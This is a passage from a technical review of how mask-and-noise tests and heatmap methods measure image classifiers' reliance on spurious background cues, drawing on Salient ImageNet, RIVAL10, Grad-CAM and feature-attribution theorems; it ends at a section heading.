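Some of the difference in this comparison may come from the network, since Neuhaus and colleagues used their own robust ResNet-50. For hummingbirds, they ruled this out by applying their method to the network behind Salient ImageNet. One of that network's five leading combinations of features represented bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, but none of its five most important single features did. Neuhaus and colleagues also found that images of plants without a koala, feeders without a hummingbird and graffiti without a freight car all mislead that network. The labels therefore missed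 cues used by the same network they were based on.

Singla and colleagues list 630 spurious features in 357 classes, while Neuhaus and colleagues list 322 in 230. These counts do not show which method is better, because Neuhaus and colleagues apply a stricter criterion. Their list is meant to include only features that can trigger a prediction of the class without the object.

How much a missed label matters depends on the test. A tester who adds noise only to labelled spurious features has none to test for the koala class, and may conclude that the model doesn't rely on any there. Missed spurious labels mostly don't affect RCS, because it adds noise to everything outside the core mask. RCS is affected more when no core map covers part of the object, because it then treats that part as background.

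### Cues that adversarial training suppresses

Some cues are missing from the robust network by design. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define them for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

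$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to image $x$. A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can make it indicate a wrong answer. Adversarial training penalises the use of such features, while standard training does not.

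Ilyas and colleagues showed with an odd experiment that standard networks do learn non-robust features. They took training images, picked a target class for each, and altered the image very slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new labels look wrong: a picture labelled "cat" may plainly show a dog. In one version the target class was random. In a harsher version it followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs became cats, and anything a person could see in the pictures taught the network the wrong lesson. They tested the new networks on ordinary images with correct labels:

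| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. In the fixed-rule version, the visible content pointed to the wrong class, so the networks must have learned from the faint patterns that the alteration added. Those patterns evidently also occur in ordinary photographs.

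Different networks seem to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is a problem for label transfer, because a robust network lacks some of the patterns that standard networks share.

How much hidden cues weaken a mask test depends on where they are in the image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive pieces of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a mask drawn for the visible cue often covers the hidden one too, and the tester has the right region but an incomplete description of the cue. A pattern unrelated to anything visible could be anywhere in the image, so the mask could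 miss it.

Researchers also disagree about how much weight non-robust features deserve. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way natural image features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one network's particular weights. A network may therefore be easy to fool because of its blind spots, even if it uses no cues that the masks miss. The relabelling experiment is better evidence for missed cues, since a new network could not have learned to classify ordinary images from another network's blind spots.

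Some cues have no specific location in an image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may not find signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps and exaggerated images cannot display. A blue tint in underwater photographs would be similar. It colours both the fish and the water, so no mask can assign it to only one of them.

### Which images and classes enter the score

The other models are also tested only on the images that most strongly activate the robust network's features. The test set has 325,000 slots, 65 for each pair of class and feature, but many images fill more than one slot, so the set includes only about 18% of ImageNet's training images. Another network's features might respond most strongly to images that rank much lower.

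RCS further restricts the images to those that rank high on at least one *core* feature. A photograph that shows the flame but leaves most of the matchstick outside the frame is less likely to qualify. Context is most useful to a classifier when the object is small, hidden or unusual, so this selection probably makes reliance on context look lower than it is in everyday use.

RCS leaves out the 15 classes whose five features are all spurious, because they have no core mask. The labels suggest that the robust network depends on context more in these classes than in any others, but they are only 1.5% of the classes. In the worst case, a model tested with hand-drawn core masks would score 0% on all 15 with noise on the surroundings and 100% with noise on the object. A standard ResNet-50's RCS would then fall from 0.46 to 0.43. DeiT-B/16's would fall further, from 0.22 to 0.10, because the gap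 between its two accuracies is so small. Real results would be much milder, so the missing classes cannot explain the large differences between models.

The network that supplied the masks may also be one of the ranked models, which could have given it an advantage. The mask network is a ResNet-50 trained with $\epsilon = 3$, and the 42 ranked models include a ResNet-50 trained with the same $\epsilon$, whose weights Salman and colleagues released in 2020. Neither of the Salient ImageNet papers states where the mask network's weights came from, so it is unclear whether the two are the same network. Neuhaus and colleagues measured the mask network's accuracy on ImageNet at 57.9%, so a simple first check would be to see whether the released weights give the same accuracy. If they are the same network, any advantage was small, since the ranked model has an RCS of 0.31, well below the average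 of 0.41 for convolutional networks.

### Four models tested with the same masks

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from tests of one spurious feature at a time. Singla and colleagues published 43 examples, each with results for four networks that had no adversarial training. Five of the examples show how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost to noise on the feature:

| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
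|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-toed sloth | 64.6 | 24.6 | 67.7 | 4.6 |
| Water buffalo | 58.5 | 44.6 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| Mountain tent | 47.7 | 10.8 | 75.4 | 20.0 |
| Police van | 44.6 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 13.8 |
| Padlock | 12.3 | 15.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 |

All four networks lose a similar amount of accuracy on the water buffalo, as one would expect if they all used the same cue. On the sloth, CLIP's accuracy falls from 67.7% on the clean images to zero on the noisy ones, while ViT-B/32 misclassifies only three more images than before.

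The differences between networks are probably due in part to general noise robustness. ResNet-50 lost more than ViT-B/32 in 42 of the 43 examples, and it seems unlikely that ResNet-50 relies more on nearly every one of these attributes. But general robustness cannot explain why CLIP loses about five times as much as ResNet-50 on padlocks and far less on police vans, because a network that was simply more fragile would do worse on both. The networks must also differ in something specific to the feature or the map.

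Sharing an architecture with the mask network can't fully explain why some models lost more than others. ResNet-50, which has the same architecture, lost more than EfficientNet-B7 in 40 of the 43 examples, possibly because the maps fit it best. But CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer, lost more than ResNet-50 in 25 of them.

If the feature responds to branches, the accuracies in the sloth result fit two explanations. The networks may really differ, with CLIP and ResNet-50 relying on branches and ViT-B/32 hardly using them. Or the label may fit some networks badly. ViT-B/32 may rely on foliage elsewhere in the picture, which the mask leaves free of noise and for which the robust network has no important feature. CLIP may ignore the branches but need the sloth's fur, which a soft mask around the branches can easily overlap.

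A control would help to tell these readings apart. The tester could add the same amount of noise to an equally large area of background where the feature is inactive, at a similar distance from the animal. If CLIP failed just as often, the branches would not explain the failures. If its accuracy recovered, the case for reliance on branches would be stronger, though the tester would still need to check for overlap with the fur. How well the maps mark what a network uses is a separate question.

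### How similar the features of different networks are

If all networks learned the same features, labels from one would apply to the others. The strongest claim of this kind comes from *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones et al., 2022), which reported that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet use similar input features and build similar internal representations, while standard ones do not. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and several datasets. It confirmed that representations grow more alike on ImageNet as $\epsilon$ increases, but with ordinary images the pattern did not hold consistently on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

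Klabunde and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the more robust the ImageNet networks were, the less often they classified an ordinary picture the same way. The disagreement seemed to come from the final layer, which turns neural features into class scores. When the researchers replaced that layer in the robust networks and trained a new one for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), the networks' classifications matched more often.

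Salient ImageNet's importance score multiplies each feature by its weight in that final layer. Two robust networks with nearly the same features could therefore have different top five features, and so different masks.

Similar representations also do not guarantee matching neural features. The four measures count two representations as identical if one is a rotated copy of the other. After a rotation, what one network stores in a single feature may be spread over hundreds in the other. The second network would still encode information about water, but none of its features could be labelled "water". The first network's map can still be used as a mask, but the similarity scores are only limited evidence that individual labels apply to the second network.

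More importantly, Klabunde and colleagues only compared networks trained with the same $\epsilon$. Salient ImageNet applies a robust network's labels to standard networks, and the evidence for doing that is less favourable. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measures how far image changes that leave one network's representation the same also do so for another. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was high among adversarially trained networks, even across architectures, but lower between standard and adversarially trained ones.

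*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 architectures by how well adversarial examples made for one fool another. Switching architecture changed the similarity more than a new random starting point or different training settings did. By that measure, a robust ResNet and a standard vision transformer are very different, since they differ in both training method and architecture.

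The best evidence for transfer comes from Neuhaus and colleagues, who looked at behaviour instead of representations. They searched nine million photographs for ones that strongly activate a spurious combination of features in their robust network but do not show the object. For classes such as the koala and the freight car, they found dozens of photographs that the robust network and three standard convolutional networks all classified as the absent object, so a cue found in a robust network can mislead standard ones too.

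It is harder to say how often a cue labelled in one robust model applies to other models, because photographs were kept only if the four networks agreed on them. Neuhaus and colleagues expect that not every network will pick up every spurious correlation. To adapt a cue to a new network, they used the training images of a class to look for the direction in the new network's features that rises and falls most closely with the cue in the robust network. Removing that direction's positive contribution to the class score made even transformers somewhat less likely to classify the cue as the object, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence of a shared cue than a noise test gives, because it identifies a direction in the second network's features that corresponds to the label.

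Testers could also look for common features from the start. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations $A$ as a code $Z$ with few active entries and a dictionary $D$, so that $ZD$ is close to $A$. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends this method to concepts shared by several vision architectures. With a shared dictionary, a tester could check whether a concept is active in each model before testing how much the model relies on it. People would still have to decide whether the concept is core or spurious, and an active concept may have no effect on the prediction.

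## Whether heatmaps mark the pixels a model uses

A correct label is of little use if the noise lands in the wrong place. Salient ImageNet uses heatmaps as masks, so the heatmaps determine which pixels receive the noise. On RIVAL10, where people drew the masks, Moayeri and colleagues used heatmaps as separate evidence about what a model relies on. A mask only has to cover the right region, but a heatmap used as evidence also has to reflect how much that region matters to the prediction.

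### From a coarse grid to a mask

A ResNet-50 reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Since each neural feature $j$ is the average of its own grid of activations, $F_j$, and the score for class $i$ is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant $b_i$, one can rewrite the score as an average over cells $c$:

$$s_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_c F_j(c)\Big) = b_i + \frac{1}{49}\sum_c \Big(\sum_j w_{i,j}F_j(c)\Big)$$

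The last bracket is what cell $c$ contributes to the class. A class activation map plots this quantity for every cell. The neural activation maps in Salient ImageNet leave out the class weights and plot $F_j$ alone. Up to this point, the grid shows exactly what each cell contributes.

Singla and Feizi turn the grid into a mask by rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, which discards how active the feature was overall. Suppose water fills a photograph and the water feature's activations range from 4 to 5. If rescaling turns the smallest value into 0 and the largest into 1, a cell with an activation of 4 gets no noise, although it contributes four fifths as much to the feature as the strongest cell. Many spurious features are broad backgrounds, where this problem is most likely to occur.

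Enlarging the grid causes a milder problem. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so the mask for a small feature such as a duck's bill also includes whatever is next to it.

### What lies behind an active cell

An active cell shows where in the grid a feature responds, but the pixels that caused the response may be elsewhere. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. The filter sizes and strides of a ResNet-50 give a cell in the last grid a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, so nearly the whole picture can affect it. Pixels close to the cell's position usually have the most influence, but the network's design doesn't guarantee this. A cell over the duck's neck could be responding partly to the water around it.

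Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this displacement is easy to measure. They changed VGG16, an older convolutional network, so that its last grid had 14 rows. They then fixed at zero every weight leading out of the bottom 9 rows and trained the network on ImageNet, so only the top 5 rows could affect the prediction. Through those 5 rows, the network could use the top 170 of the image's 224 pixel rows. The 5 rows directly cover only the top 80, so pixel rows 81 to 170 affect the prediction only through cells higher up in the image.

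Despite this theoretical limit, heatmaps may still fit well in practice. The best evidence that they do comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who compared the neural features of a robust ResNet-50 with hand-drawn outlines of attributes. For each feature, they took the ten training images of a class that activated it most, made a heatmap for each and kept the pixels above half the maximum. They then measured the intersection over union (IOU) with the outline, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For the floppy ears of dogs, the best feature had an average IOU of 0.50, and the average on test images was above 0.5.

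An IOU of 0.5 is fairly good for such a coarse grid, but if the two regions are equally large, a third of the heatmap lies outside the ears. Moayeri and colleagues also picked the best match among all the features, whereas Salient ImageNet uses the maps of the features that matter most for a class, however well they match. And a good overlap shows that the feature is active where the ears are, but doesn't show that the ears' pixels activate it.

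Crowd workers could also judge what a feature responds to from images altered to exaggerate it. To make these images, Singla and Feizi take 25 large steps that raise the feature's value, and they cap the total change at 500. If this cap uses the same measure of distance as $\epsilon$ in adversarial training, it has no effect, because two images of this size can differ by at most about 388. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 3$ makes the network stable only under far smaller changes. The exaggerated image is therefore unlike anything from training, and the feature may not respond to the same thing in it as in an ordinary photograph. The workers mostly relied on the heatmaps, so an error in a heatmap could affect the label as well as the mask.

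One could test the maps directly by adding noise under a map and measuring how far the feature's value falls in the robust network, then repeating this on an equally large area elsewhere. If the map marks the pixels the feature depends on, the value should fall much more with noise under the map than with noise elsewhere. This test needs no human judgement and checks the map before anyone uses it on another model.

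### Overlap, gaps and the 2022 repair

The original masks had two visible faults. Core and spurious masks overlapped, because each feature has its own map, and a core map and a spurious map can both be close to 1 at the same pixel. The masks also left gaps. A feature that responds to a dog's ears has a map of the ears, so the merged core mask covers the whole dog only if other core features respond to the rest of it.

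Singla and colleagues fixed both the overlap and the gaps in 2022. They counted everything outside the core mask as non-core, so the two masks add up to 1 at every pixel and cannot overlap. They filled the gaps by dilating the core mask 15 times, which widens it by 30 pixels in each direction, almost the width of one grid cell.

Thirty pixels is a lot in a picture 224 pixels wide. The table shows what dilation does to a square object in the middle of the picture whose mask already fitted perfectly:

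| Width of object | Share of picture before | Share of picture after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels | 7% | 29% |
| 150 pixels | 45% | 88% |

After widening, the "core" mask is three quarters background for the small object, and only 12% of the picture is left as surroundings for the large one. Real maps have soft edges and miss parts of the object, so widening the mask corrects a real fault, but how serious these side effects are depends on the object's size and how well the original map fitted it.

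Dilation can also overstate how much a model relies on the object. Suppose a classifier recognises ducks by the ripples right next to them. The widened mask includes these ripples, so core accuracy stays high when noise is added outside the mask, and spurious accuracy falls when noise is added inside it. The classifier gets a high RCS, as if it relied on the duck. Singla and colleagues note, in discussing training with such masks, that the amount of dilation determines how much surrounding context a model may use without penalty, and that dilation favours spurious features close to the object. They trained their models with undilated masks but tested them with dilated ones.

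The ranking would still hold if all models used nearby context to the same extent. Recomputing RCS after 0, 5, 10 and 15 rounds of dilation would largely settle whether they do.

### Two results for the same architecture

The two studies' results for a standard ResNet-50 show how much the definition of the mask can matter. In the original study, Singla and Feizi found that noise on core regions and noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy by similar amounts, at every noise strength and in all four standard networks they tested. They concluded that the networks do not significantly distinguish between the two kinds of region. In the revised study, Singla and colleagues reported that noise on the core lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 34.64 percentage points, more than four times the 7.75-point drop from noise everywhere else.

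Two of the other networks from the original study also appear, at least by name, in the later one and show the same change. Noise on the core lowered the accuracy of Wide ResNet-50 by 11.68 points and that of EfficientNet-B4 by 4.85, while noise elsewhere slightly raised the accuracy of both.

It would be wrong to credit the new masks with the whole difference, because other things changed too:

| | Original study | Revised study |
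|---|---|---|
| Noise on the object | Merged core maps | Merged core maps, widened |
| Noise off the object | Merged spurious maps | Everything outside the widened core mask |
| Images | Different sets for the two kinds of noise | The same set for both |
| Classes | 229 for core noise, 93 for spurious noise | 985 for both |
| Result for ResNet-50 | Similar drops | 34.64 and 7.75 points |

Putting noise on the entire background should, if anything, do more damage than putting it on the labelled spurious features alone. Widening the core mask works in the opposite direction, since it adds noise to the object in one test and removes noise from around the object in the other. Removing the overlap does too, because the old spurious masks often put noise on the object itself.

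The choice of classes probably also matters. The original study could measure noise on spurious features only in the 93 classes that had one, which are the classes where we would expect a model to depend on context. About two thirds of the 985 classes in the revised test have no labelled spurious feature. The same ResNet-50 would probably look more reliant on objects in those 985 classes than in the original 93.

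Applying the old and new masks to the same images would separate these causes. Until someone does, it is sensible to conclude only that tests of nearly the same models can support conflicting claims when their masks, images and classes differ. One claim is that networks treat objects and backgrounds alike, and the other is that the object matters far more.

### Grad-CAM as a second opinion

If masks are this delicate, a method that needs no mask would be welcome as a check. Moayeri and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which extends class activation maps to networks whose final stage is more complicated than an average. It works with the derivative of the class score $y$ with respect to each cell, meaning how fast the score rises when activity in that cell rises slightly. For every grid $B^{(v)}$ in the chosen layer, Grad-CAM averages this derivative over all $n$ cells to get one weight, $\alpha_v$,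 then adds up the weighted grids:

$$\text{map}(c) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_v \alpha_v B^{(v)}(c)\Big), \qquad \alpha_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} \frac{\partial y}{\partial B^{(v)}(c')}$$

Cells whose total is negative become 0, so the map leaves out evidence against the class.

On RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for each model, kept the pixels above half the maximum and measured their overlap (IOU) with the hand-drawn outline of the object. The models' average overlap was similar, even though their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) differed widely. Moayeri and colleagues infer that heatmaps may not fully show what a model is sensitive to, and that the noise test detects differences the maps don't show.

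Alternatively, the models may rely on objects to a similar degree, as the heatmaps suggest, and the noise scores may differ because noise disturbs some models more than others. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The similar overlaps may also conflict less with the RFS ranking than they seem to, because applying a cut-off before measuring overlap discards differences in the heatmap values. Suppose one model's map has a value of 1 on the duck and 0.4 on the water, and another's has 1 on the duck and 0.1 on the water. The first model draws much more on the water, but a cut-off of 0.5 removes the water from both maps, so the two models get the same IOU. Similar overlaps are therefore weak evidence of similar reliance and not a strong reason to distrust the RFS ranking.

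The maps were more useful for finding candidate cues. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background, then looked at the lowest-ranked ones. Water and coasts stood out in pictures of ships, and twigs and bird feeders in pictures of birds. Overlap varied much more between classes than between models. Ships and birds were among the classes with low foreground sensitivity in the noise test, so the two methods' results match better for classes than for models.

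### Highlighting pixels that cannot matter

A heatmap can settle a dispute only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a well-known test of this, the randomisation check. The test scrambles what a network has learned, for instance by replacing its weights with random numbers, and then makes the heatmap again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, some methods were independent of both the model and the data, while Grad-CAM passed.

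Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Failing it is not entirely conclusive, because random filters still respond to edges. If a trained network relies on an object's outline, its map may resemble a random network's map even if it correctly marks the pixels the trained network uses.

The network with the disconnected grid rows provides a stricter test because part of the correct map is known. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect its output, so a faithful map should be blank there. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested it on 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part, and on 100 generated pictures of one animal stacked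 on another. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the unusable part and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49%.

| Method | Composite pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

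Grad-CAM's error comes from using a single weight for each grid. Suppose the derivative is 2 in the top half of a grid and 0 in the bottom half. Grad-CAM applies the average, 1, everywhere, so any activity in the bottom half appears on the map even though it has no effect on the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM on average gives a positive value to any disconnected location where the image isn't black.

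HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each cell by its own derivative, but it misses some pixels that the model does use. Its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, even though many rows of pixels there affected the prediction through cells higher up. Marking the right pixels would require tracing influence back through the earlier layers, which neither method does.

How far this undermines the maps in mask and noise tests depends on the network. A ResNet averages the cells of its last grid, so every cell has the same weight in the class score and the derivative is the same everywhere. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore agree when applied to that grid, and Grad-CAM's averaging causes no error. Neural activation maps avoid this error too, because they don't use derivatives. The displacement between cells and pixels remains. In a vision transformer, patches can differ in their influence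 on the score, so averaging the derivatives can cause errors. This matters for RIVAL10, where Moayeri and colleagues compared the maps of ResNets with those of transformers.

### Models with a planted cue

Researchers can also get a known answer by planting the spurious feature themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

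They checked whether a model relied on the cue by adding it to images the model had assigned to other classes. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, they labeled it spurious. If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class, they labeled it normal. This tests reliance more directly than a noise test does, because it adds the cue itself and checks whether the prediction changes to the cue's class.

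With both kinds of model in hand, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps in three ways:

- On images that contain the cue, does the spurious model's map single out the cue? This is the situation of someone who already suspects it.
- On images without the cue, do the maps of the spurious and the normal model differ? If they don't, a person who has never thought of the cue gets no warning.
- On images that contain the cue, does the normal model's map look like the spurious model's? If it does, the map raises a false alarm.

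One study tested four methods that score each pixel (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation). The resulting heatmaps could detect a spurious cue when the tester knew what it was and it was easy to see. They did worse when the cue was a blurred background. On images without the cue, they could not conclusively distinguish a model that relied on it from a normal one. They were also prone to false alarms, in which they indicated that the normal model relied on a cue it did not use.

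Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some had been warned about possible spurious cues. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. The concept scores helped people detect reliance on spurious cues, but only when they had been warned and the cue was visible. The heatmaps and training images didn't help, even with a warning.

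The study did not test Grad-CAM, so its results apply to that method by analogy at best. The false alarms are the most troubling result for anyone who uses heatmaps to back up a noise test. If a map can highlight a tag that a model ignores, a map that highlights the sea behind a ship does not prove that the model uses the sea. The crowd workers behind Salient ImageNet had an easier job than the participants in this study, because they had to identify what was highlighted but not work out whether a model depended on it.

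The negative result may not hold for every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any kind of explanation by how well it reveals spurious correlations the user doesn't know about, and concludes that some explanations may reveal them effectively. It also notes that the field has no generally agreed method for comparing explanations, which helps explain why studies reach different conclusions.

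### What theory rules out

Some of the trouble is not specific to any dataset. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that give each input feature $j$, such as a pixel, a number $\Phi_j$ for its part in the output $f(x)$. Many of these methods compare $x$ with a baseline $\mu$, for example an all-black image or the training data. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

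$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

Suppose someone wants to use these numbers to decide between two hypotheses about a model, say that its output changes when a certain pixel changes slightly, or that it doesn't. The sensitivity of the decision rule is its guaranteed chance of detecting a change when there is one, and the specificity its guaranteed chance of reporting none when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method

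$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves exactly this. The theorem has conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood under study.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.
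- The user draws the conclusion from the attribution alone, and the guarantee has to hold for every model in the set.

Two models can have the same attribution for a pixel but respond differently when it is darkened slightly. In a one-pixel example, the pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The second model's score stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then climbs to 0.6 at 0.8. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.6 for both models, because both scores rise by 0.6 between the baseline and the image. Making the pixel slightly darker lowers only the second model's score.

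To test whether the problem arises in trained networks and not only in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets (handwritten digits, items of clothing and CIFAR-10). They then tried to predict from the attributions whether changing a pixel would change the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. So did three simpler methods that the theorem does not cover (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME). On tabular data, such as credit records, these simpler methods sometimes did much better, perhaps because the models were simpler too.

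These experiments treat every pixel as a separate feature, but a mask covers thousands of pixels, and a method that fails on single pixels may still find the right region. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover Grad-CAM or activation maps. The theorem wouldn't apply to the last stage of a ResNet, because the score is linear in the grid cells and attribution is easy for linear models. Attribution is difficult because the layers between the pixels and the grid are far from linear.

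*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information, as a duck and the water around it might. The central argument is four lines long and has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. Its only assumption is the Rashomon property, which means that some equally good models use the features differently. If one good model relies more on the duck and another more on the water, a ranking that stays the same for both must misdescribe one of them. A ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them, so it is not stable, and a ranking that declares a tie is not complete.

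In photographs where ducks nearly always appear with water, the two cues are close to collinear. The theorem doesn't rule out an accurate account of one particular network, but it does mean that a classifier's accuracy on such photographs can't show which cue it relies on more, and that there may be real differences between models whose heatmaps look similar. This gives some support to Moayeri and colleagues' reading of their RIVAL10 result, though it doesn't show that RFS measures those differences correctly.

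Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability, and without false alarms, whether a 5% change in the pixels can shift the output by more than 1%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. A mask and noise test also runs the model on altered inputs, which gives it an advantage over any heatmap in this respect. But the number of runs needed for such a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and a mask covers thousands. The guarantee also applies only to the change that the tester makes. A noise test can show that a model responds to noise in the water, but whether this shows that the model relies on water depends on what the noise does.

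## How added noise misleads apart from the region it covers

Even when a mask is placed perfectly, the effect of the noise inside it remains uncertain. Singla and Feizi preferred Gaussian noise to a black patch mainly because it keeps the content visible, and they add that camera sensors and circuits also produce such noise. Gaussian noise also suits soft masks because it fades out with the mask and leaves no hard edge. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* that Gaussian noise can stand in for a mixture of other kinds, because many small independent disturbances tend to add up to something roughly Gaussian.

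The camera argument has limits. Camera noise covers the whole picture, so a photograph would not show a sharp duck on a grainy pond. A $\sigma$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white, which is far more grain than most photographs have. The noisy image is still out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model trained on, though probably less so than an image with a blacked-out region.

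The main cost comes from the main advantage. If the content stays visible, a model can go on using it.

### What noise destroys and what it leaves

Each pixel gets its own random change, so the changes largely cancel when a network averages over many pixels. The average of $n$ pixels is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. At $\sigma = 0.25$ this gives:

| Area averaged | Typical error in its brightness |
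|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.25 |
| 5 by 5 pixels | 0.05 |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 0.016 |
| 32 by 32 pixels | 0.008 |

This noise hides a feather pattern whose brightness varies by 0.1 from one pixel to the next, but a pond that is 0.1 darker than its bank is still easy to distinguish from the bank.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe the same thing in terms of frequencies. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves (low frequencies) carry broad areas of light and colour, and fast waves (high frequencies) carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies, so it overwhelms fine detail first.

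The information that survives added noise can be enough to classify an image. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on filtered images. Models got over 30% right when the images had lost nearly all detail and looked like "simple globs of color", and 50% right when only high frequencies remained, in patterns almost invisible to people. Because these models were trained on filtered images, the results show how much information each frequency band contains, not how much of it an ordinary model uses.

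### A classifier that reads the colour of the sea

A hypothetical classifier illustrates how this affects the test. It subtracts the average red value of everything around the hull from the average blue value, and outputs "ship" if the difference is above 0.10. In the tester's photographs, the sea gives a difference of 0.20.

If the surroundings fill half of a 224 × 224 picture, or about 25,000 pixels, noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ shifts each colour average by about 0.0016 and their difference by about 0.0022. The difference would have to fall by 0.10, about 45 times as much, to change the classifier's answer. Noise on the sea therefore never lowers the classifier's accuracy, even though the classifier relies only on the sea.

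If the classifier also needs to detect fine rivets on the hull, noise on the sea still has no effect, so core accuracy is 100%. Noise on the hull hides the rivets, so spurious accuracy is 0% and RCS is 1, the best possible score. The same classifier would miss every ship in dry dock. Premise 3, that the classifier doesn't use a region if noise there doesn't lower accuracy, fails here even though the classifier has no second cue to fall back on.

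Moayeri and colleagues clip noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1, which pulls averages towards grey. At their strongest noise, 210/255, a black area averages about 0.28 and a white one about 0.72. Weak noise on RIVAL10 mostly removes detail, but with clipping, strong noise also weakens colour and coarse contrast. The noise formula for Salient ImageNet has no clipping step.

### Texture or local shape

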